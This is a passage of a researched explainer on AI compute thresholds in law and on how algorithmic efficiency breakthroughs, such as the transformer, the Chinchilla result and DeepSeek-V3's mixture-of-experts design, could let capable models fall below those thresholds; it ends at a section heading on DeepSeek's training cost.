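# Sudden algorithmic breakthroughs, compute thresholds and the search for better measures of AI capability

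## Why rules count training compute, and how a breakthrough would defeat them

A compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of computing operations used to train an AI model, above which extra rules apply to the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order, but California has since put the same number into state law.

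These rules assume that training a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computing. An algorithmic breakthrough, as the term is used here, is a discovery that cuts the computing needed for a given ability by a large factor, faster than the rules can be changed. Such a discovery would make the assumption false.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Pretraining is the first stage of training and traditionally by far the largest. During pretraining, a computer runs the model over a huge body of text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text slightly better. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs.

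Total training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington University's journal of law and technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a common chip that can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

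For an ordinary language model there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because, for every token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more operations when the computer works out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is a bit under two-thirds of the European threshold and about a sixteenth of the Californian one.

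The European Commission's 2025 guidelines contain similar examples. In one, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same figure the shortcut gives. In another, based on hardware use, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips amount to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second on each chip.

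People disagree about what to include in a model's training compute. The AI Act counts everything that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the making of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% and many outside companies repeat it on the same model. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The count is therefore an imprecise measure of a model's abilities even without the discovery of a better way to pretrain. It also leaves out the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, which can raise its abilities further. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing regimes, found none that imposes a duty based on this compute.

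### What made compute attractive to regulators

The main argument for counting training compute is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its training compute, size and data grow together. Models with lower error tend to do better at real tasks, and models that do better can do more harm. Each of these relationships is only approximate. In the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions could hardly add or subtract, and the skill then appeared abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

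Training compute has a practical advantage over tests of the model because the developer knows the number in advance. Nobody starts a training run costing tens of millions of dollars without budgeting the chips and weeks it will need. The AI Act's recitals note that providers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. A regulator can then require precautions, such as protection against theft, during the run.

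Outsiders can also check afterwards how much compute a developer used for training. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and an auditor can use those chip-hours to estimate the number of operations without seeing the developer's data or the model's design. Outside testers need much deeper access to measure a model's abilities, and two competent testers can get different results.

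A high compute threshold mainly burdens developers with large budgets. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, which they admit were optimistic, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so a university group or start-up would not reach either by accident. A lower threshold would quickly draw such groups in. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and over 200 by the time of the article. The Commission nevertheless uses 10^23, together with a test of generality, to decide which models are general-purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it chose a single number that developers can estimate rather than a list of tasks or capabilities.

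Finally, compute is hard to manipulate. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but if it uses less compute in training, it gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler note that this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", which is the most important condition in the case for compute. They point out that better algorithms are natural progress and not an attempt at evasion, but the rule fails in the same way whatever the developers' motives.

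### The arithmetic of failure

Suppose a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended computer systems, takes K operations of training with today's methods. If algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method yields per operation, rises by a factor of E, the same ability takes K/E operations. A threshold of T operations covers every model with the ability as long as K/E stays above T. The rule's safety margin is therefore K/T, the factor by which efficiency can rise before a model with the ability can fall below the threshold.

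Suppose a rule sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and training a model with a certain ability takes 2 × 10^26. If efficiency improves threefold every year, the compute required falls to the threshold after ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates of efficiency improvement that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the requirement falls to the threshold in about two months.

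If someone then found a method ten times as efficient, the compute requirement would immediately drop to 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Steady efficiency gains of threefold a year would take about 25 months to produce the same drop.

This simple model leaves out some complications. Nobody knows K until an AI model has shown the ability. There may also be no single E, because a new method may help more with programming than with biology, or more in large training runs than in small ones. Cheaper chips let more people afford K operations but do not change K.

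The obvious repair is to move the line down tenfold as well, to 10^25. It does bring the new models back under the rule. It also brings in models that someone made with the older method and the same number of operations:

| Method | Training FLOP | Has the ability? | Above a 10^26 line? | Above a 10^25 line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New, ten times as efficient | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
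| Old | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |

The lower two models used the same number of operations, so no compute threshold can separate them. The weaker one is about as capable as a new-method model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would stay below even the lowered threshold. As more small developers cross the lowered threshold, a regulator also comes under pressure to raise it again. Heim and Koessler describe this as a dilemma, because efficiency gains are a reason both to lower a threshold, since less compute now produces the same risk, and to raise it, since the duties now fall on start-ups and academics.

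A rule could avoid this problem by using effective compute, which is training FLOP multiplied by efficiency (E) relative to a reference date, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The new-method model in the table would then count as 2 × 10^26 and the old-method model beneath it as 2 × 10^25. But there is no agreement on which performance test to use to measure E. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was suitable for a company's internal use but advised regulators against it.

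### Why a jump is worse than a drift

A regulator can plan for gradual algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to re-examine the American threshold at least every couple of months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.2 in two months, so a threshold set 20% lower than necessary would hold until the next review. With yearly reviews, the buffer would have to be threefold. A buffer against a sudden breakthrough would have to be as large as the efficiency gain, which nobody knows beforehand.

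Amending a legal rule takes longer than a two-month review. A US agency normally has to publish a draft and wait for comments first. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that Congress authorise interim rules, which take effect before comments are collected, and warns that outdated definitions have proved useless or even harmful in other fast-moving technologies. Officials would still need to know about a breakthrough before they could respond with an interim rule.

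The hardware is already in place. At the speed per chip in the Commission's H100 example, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days takes about 53,000 chips. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, about 5,300 chips could achieve the same result in the same time. A developer who wanted to grow from 5,300 chips to 53,000 would have to order the extra chips, house them and find the electricity, which takes time and attracts attention. New software has the same effect for everyone who already owns 5,300 chips, and there are many such owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's supply. Barnett extrapolates the trend to the point where a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governance through compute is no longer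 feasible.

Secrecy makes the delay longer. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to show that leading developers now keep such advances to themselves, and that the advances spread through leaks, employees who change jobs and rivals who make the same discovery. Under a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP, a company that finds a tenfold improvement and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has no duty to report the model or the method, so the regulator may well learn of the improvement only when competitors do.

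### Access and performance

As a better method spreads, its effect on each actor depends on how much compute that actor has. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less compute, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given compute budget yields more performance, so the actors who were already ahead go further. They write performance as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and f stands for the state of the algorithms. A better f lowers the b needed to reach a given p and raises the p that a given b can reach. They took the idea from Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, who worked it out in 2020 for methods that need less data.

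A hypothetical example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose three developers have budgets of 10^27, 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the dangerous ability again needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method. At first, only the richest developer can produce it. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the middle developer's budget is equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method, which is enough. After another tenfold gain, the poorest developer can produce it too. By then the richest has the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP, and possibly abilities that no one has seen before. Throughout, a 10^26 threshold covers only the richest developer.

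Pilz and colleagues draw a fairly hopeful conclusion from this pattern. Dangerous abilities should appear first at the largest spenders, so a government that watches those developers learns of the abilities early and has some time to prepare before they spread. This is probably the best argument for keeping a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is a usable interval between the leader and the rest. A sudden tenfold gain removes that interval in the example, because the middle developer reaches the ability at once instead of after about 21 months of threefold progress. The second is that the leaders keep training above the threshold. A leading developer can use its efficiency gain to train an equally capable model with less compute, or use the spare chips for something other than a single large training run, and then the most capable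 models may fall below the threshold too.

The leaders' advantage has other limits. Smaller actors catch up on tasks where extra performance stops being useful, such as reading handwritten digits. And in fields that favour the attacker, with biotechnology as the usual example, a responsible company's better model may offer little protection against somebody else's somewhat worse one.

### How the worry developed

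Shavit (2023) proposed an early and unusually concrete way for a government, or a rival state under a treaty, to verify that nobody had carried out a forbidden training run. The paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, is named after a DeepMind language model. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and their owners would keep records of training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare the snapshots with the records. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

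The system's reliance on large runs is visible in its mathematics. Let q be the share of an owner's chips that took part in the forbidden run. To catch the run with probability p, in the simplest case where every chip involved has saved a snapshot, an inspector has to sample

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. For a 90% chance of detection and a run on a fifth of the chips, s is 11. If a tenfold efficiency gain lets the owner do the same thing on a fiftieth of the chips, s rises to 114. That is more work but still practicable, and it is roughly what Shavit had in mind in answering the objection from algorithmic progress: enforcement could compensate by "gradually increasing" its reach to smaller amounts of specialised compute.

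Shavit acknowledges, however, that training runs small enough to fit on unmonitored hardware would escape detection, no matter how many chips the inspector samples. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and people can also train on consumer chips with some loss of efficiency. Shavit writes that the system is useful only if the most dangerous models continue to need large-scale training, and describes intense disagreement among researchers about how long that will last. Shavit also asks for principled ways to set thresholds based on the abilities that training would produce, since scaling laws could not yet predict those abilities reliably.

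In 2024, when the argument had turned to existing law, the computer scientist Sara Hooker attacked hard-coded thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a criticism quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler replied that a threshold is only a first filter, with closer tests to follow, and that any shift in the relationship between compute and risk would probably come gradually over an extended period. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter flags, with some extra work, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets those tests. A breakthrough would produce misses of this kind. The reply therefore depends heavily on change being gradual, and by 2026 Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was less willing to rely on that. Barnett lists both continued algorithmic progress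 and new, far more efficient paradigms among the developments that would be almost impossible to reverse, and argues that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would likely have to restrict some of the research itself.

### Five tests for a measure

Any measure that might replace or supplement training compute must have some of compute's strengths and also do well what compute does badly. Five questions cover most of these requirements.

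1. Can the developer and the regulator know it before training, or at least before release? Compute does very well here.
2. Does it register a breakthrough? If a new method gives the same ability for a tenth of the operations, the measure should stay where it was for a model of the same ability. Compute falls tenfold and so fails by construction. This question pulls against the one before it, because a measure of what went into a model is available early and insensitive to how well the developer used it, while a measure of what came out has to wait until there is something to test.
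3. Can a regulator compare it across developers? An operation is the same in every data centre, although companies may differ over which operations to include. A score that depends on a company's private data or private test may mean little next to another company's score.
4. Does it resist gaming? A developer should not be able to lower the number while keeping the ability. With a fixed algorithm compute passes. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a known way around it.
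5. Does it track dangerous tasks? The concern behind the rules is help with weapons, attacks on computer systems and loss of human control, and a model can be good at predicting text or passing exams without being equally good at any of these. Compute bears on them only through the loose chain from operations to prediction error to general ability.

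## The transformer and Chinchilla: how sudden past efficiency gains were

Two advances in language models are good candidates for large, sudden efficiency gains. In 2017 researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design that has dominated language modelling since. In 2022 DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been splitting their training budgets badly between bigger models and more text.

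### What the transformer replaced

Before 2017, the leading language and translation systems were mostly recurrent neural networks, often of a kind called LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network processes text one token at a time. After each token it updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, which acts as its memory of the text so far. Each update depends on the previous state, so the computer cannot start on the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth. This wastes much of the capacity of AI chips, which are built to do many calculations in parallel. The design also makes connections between distant tokens hard to learn, because information from the first token has to persist through 99 updates to reach the hundredth.

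A transformer connects the positions directly, through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A pronoun's query, for example, may match the key of the noun it refers to. During training, the computer can make all these comparisons at the same time. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, which mattered little for the single sentences in a translation test.

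Parallel processing saves time, but a compute threshold counts operations, and the transformer reduced those too. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) compared it with earlier systems on English-to-French translation, using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. The larger transformer in the paper scored 41.8 after about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP of training, or three and a half days on eight chips. The best earlier result, 41.29, came from an ensemble, a group of models that make their predictions jointly, and had taken 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 50 times as much. The best earlier single model had scored 40.56 with a tenth of the ensemble's compute, 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about five times the transformer's. The gain was therefore between fivefold and fiftyfold, depending on the comparison, and later attempts to measure it have not narrowed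 the range.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The Chinchilla result needed no new kind of network. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their models 5.5 times larger but train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

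Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and amount of text. Each method showed that the two should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. With ten times the compute, the model should be roughly 3.2 times larger and train on roughly 3.2 times as much text.

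The Chinchilla team traced the earlier mistake partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its runs and read off results partway through, before the small final adjustments. That made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, and distorted the comparison between adding text and adding parameters. Many of the models Kaplan's team trained were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

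For a test at full scale, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The 6 × N × D shortcut gives slightly different figures for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Training FLOP by the shortcut | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
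| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (harder reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on all but four of the BIG-bench tasks. Competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. The comparison with Gopher is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the way of splitting text into tokens and the mix of data, and because it rests on only two large training runs. But DeepMind had predicted the result from small experiments, and the gap between the two models is wide.

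Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data cuts the operations needed to reach a given error by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models. That gain is much smaller than the transformer's, but it was available sooner, because a developer who had read the Chinchilla paper could apply it to the next training run without buying chips or designing a new network. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute, so a compute threshold would have treated them alike.

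Developers have since deliberately moved away from the Chinchilla split. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, about 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on far more text takes more compute to reach the same error, but it is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with many users. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, for example, has over 200 tokens per parameter. Its developer could have reached the same error with fewer training operations by using a larger model and accepting higher running costs. A developer just above a compute threshold could use this small efficiency gain to get below it without any new discovery.

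### Measuring the average pace

Two cases do not give a rate. To estimate one, Ho and colleagues collected published results for over 400 language models on three standard bodies of text and found enough information to use about 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. They started from the formula Hoffmann's team had fitted, which gives a model's error L from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

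E is the error that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the text grows. Ho and colleagues added the publication date Y, measured from a reference year Y₀:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

If a and b are positive, a newer model makes fewer errors than an older one with the same parameters and tokens, as if it had more of both. According to the fit, effective parameters double every (α/a) × ln 2 years and effective data doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates.

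The estimated compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. That range may be too narrow, since the conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time. Parker Whitfill objected that the method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, and argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

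A more basic limitation is that the formula assumes smooth exponential progress, so it will produce a smooth exponential even from data that contain a breakthrough. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot reliably show progress over short periods or the effect of a single invention. They tried two variants. The first let the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress looked much faster after the change when the year was 2017, but the other years made little difference, and the test was too weak to support a firm conclusion. The second added a separate term for transformers. The transformer's estimated gain was equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress.

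Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues warn against taking the estimate literally. Over the same period, developers increased the compute they used about a million-fold, so most of the improvement came from using more compute.

### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. In each ablation, they replaced one component of a modern transformer with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the famous improvements of the period were small. None of the changes they tried in activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers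 reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced only 7.9-fold. Including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokens and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold.

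That leaves a factor of about 290 to explain. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of it comes from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformers' error fell more steeply as compute increased. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better level. Replacing the transformer's newer components with older ones barely changed how steeply error fell, so those newer components help small and large models about equally.

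Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. The efficiency gain then grows in proportion to C^(1 − p/q) for as long as both trends hold, so it has no fixed value.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer improves efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla split 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total should be calculated from logarithms, which gives the transformer and the Chinchilla split 88% between them.

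The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from small experiments and could be badly off. None of the transformers had more than 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls the extrapolation heroic, since it spans about five orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs at scale, and a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The steeper slope is more believable, because a separate study of speech models found the same difference between the two designs.

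Another explanation is that much of the progress was in the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested combinations of old and new model designs with old and new training text, from the web pages behind GPT-2 to a heavily filtered collection from 2025. Most of the improvement came with the newer text, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so both findings can be right. Filtering text better takes patient work by many people and is less likely than a new architecture to bring a sudden gain.

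### What a gain that grows with scale means for a rule

The simple model of how a threshold fails used a single efficiency factor, E, but if gains depend on scale, each developer has a different E. The table uses the same three developers as before and a dangerous ability that needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method. It compares a discovery that gives everyone a tenfold efficiency gain with one whose gain is tenfold at 2 × 10^26 old-method FLOP and grows as C^0.4, roughly the slope implied by Epoch AI's reading of the LSTM experiment. Each entry shows the old-method compute equivalent to a developer's budget after the discovery.

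| Budget (FLOP) | Same gain for all | Gain grows with scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 |

The smallest developer gets much less out of the second kind of discovery, which leaves it 24 times short of the dangerous ability. An equal gain would have left it seven times short. This is good news for a regulator who mainly fears that the ability will spread to people with few chips. The largest developer pulls far ahead. The middle developer gets the ability in both cases without crossing a 10^26 threshold.

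A gain of this kind is also hard to notice early. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that researchers tried in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare. Its value became clear only once models had grown. An official who wanted advance warning of breakthroughs would have to spot such methods while they still looked unremarkable, and the people best placed to try them at scale work for the large developers.

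A discovery of this kind also can't do much without the hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that in automated AI research, even a leap in algorithm quality helps only when there is enough training compute to exploit it.

### Newer estimates, and the price of use

Estimates of progress in training efficiency have risen since 2024. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI researchers put many tests on one scale, with funding from Google DeepMind. Their main method gives a gain of about sixfold a year, and two others give 10-fold and 20-fold. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho said the guess might change from one day to the next.

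The highest estimates come from measuring how fast others catch up with an ability that some model already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute required falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes other models look efficient by comparison. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be an absurd 5^12, or 244 million. But the fivefold difference between two leading developers in the same summer shows that the field's efficiency at a given date is an average over very different companies.

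All these figures concern training. People often confuse them with the fall in the price of using a finished model, which is even faster than most of them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. The price fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter, and the rate slowed to 32% a quarter two years later.

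Much of this fall in price has nothing to do with training efficiency. Chips get cheaper, and companies cut their prices when competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year and, after allowing for competition and hardware, attributed only about threefold to better algorithms. That threefold gain is in running models, not training them. Training efficiency is often said to improve threefold a year too, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence. Training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests makes it cheaper to use but more expensive to train. A thirteenfold fall in price is therefore not evidence that dangerous models will need a thirteenth of the training compute next year.

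### What it takes to find a better method

If large efficiency gains undermine thresholds, a government might try to prevent the gains by limiting the compute available for research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how well that would have worked in the past. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including side experiments, and recorded the combined speed of the chips the inventors used.

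The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one modern chip would do in less than a day at the speed in the European Commission's H100 example. A quarter of the improvements took almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half the list. Barnett thinks even this overstates the effect, because researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

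Among algorithmic improvements that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the compute required grew 2.53-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical improvement of this kind would need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then hold some research back. Barnett counted only the compute that successful papers reported, which leaves out failed attempts, later work showing that a method still helped in large models, and anything companies kept secret.

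The missing follow-up work links Barnett's finding to the one by Gundlach and colleagues. If the best methods show their full value only at scale, a compute cap could let people invent them but stop them from finding out how good they are. The transformer clearly beat its rivals in its first experiments, which used little compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also used small models to find the better split of compute between model size and training data, but nobody could be sure that it held for a large model until DeepMind used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train Chinchilla.

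### Steady only on average

In other fields, algorithms have mostly improved in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, which found fairly smooth improvement on a scale of years. Language models have also improved smoothly over the long run, but a few large steps seem to account for much of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues call this pattern punctuated, and the evidence supports them even if one discounts their largest numbers.

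On the more cautious estimates, the gains were large but not enormous. At the average pace Ho and colleagues found, Chinchilla's two- to fourfold gain equalled 8 to 17 months of progress, and the transformer's sevenfold gain equalled two years. If a regulator had reviewed a threshold every year and left a threefold margin, Chinchilla would have used up most or all of that margin at once, and the transformer would have gone well past it.

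The next step could be more abrupt. Even the most compute-intensive translation systems of 2017 used only about 10^21 FLOP in training, so developers could not get most of the transformer's advantage at first. The advantage grew as they increased training compute by about fourfold a year, so a single invention appeared in the statistics as years of steady progress. A company that found an equally scale-dependent method now would already own the chips and could get the whole gain in its next training run.

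## DeepSeek and the reasoning models: strong systems below the European threshold

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model whose training took about a third as many operations as the European threshold. V3 came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models, on standard tests. A month later DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3 a little further, which matched OpenAI's o1 at competition mathematics. Both models were open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published their parameters and anyone with enough hardware could run or modify them. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, apparently because investors concluded that good models would need fewer chips.

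### Counting V3's operations

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 671 billion parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Idle parameters cost no operations, so the smaller number goes into the shortcut formula, along with 14.8 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. DeepSeek's chip-hours offer a rough check on this estimate. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, so the estimate implies that each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The European Commission's H100 example assumes 4.9 × 10^14. Even at that higher speed, pretraining would have taken 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, under half the European threshold.

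Outsiders can verify V3's size from the published parameters but have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text. To reach 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on 45 trillion tokens, three times what it reported.

### Where the savings came from

The largest saving in operations came from a mixture-of-experts design. In a conventional transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Most of V3's parameters sit in small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores and to a shared expert that handles every token. If a few experts get most of the tokens, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek therefore adjusts each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

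Training a conventional model with 671 billion parameters on the same text would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold. That model would also have been better, so the gain in efficiency is well below the 18-fold difference in operations.

DeepSeek also compressed the attention mechanism. A transformer in use stores a key and a value for every earlier token, and in a long conversation these fill the chip's memory. V3 instead stores one short list of numbers per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. The third saving came from low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the training with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones, which is faster and takes less memory.

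Of these three techniques, only the mixture of experts greatly reduces the number of operations. Compressed attention mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run, and eight-bit arithmetic lets a chip do more operations per second. A compute threshold doesn't reflect these last two, although both help a developer with few chips.

All of this built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture of experts in transformers to a Google translation system of 2020, and notes that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. An official who followed the research could have anticipated the design, though probably not how well it would work at this size.

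### What the $5.6 million left out

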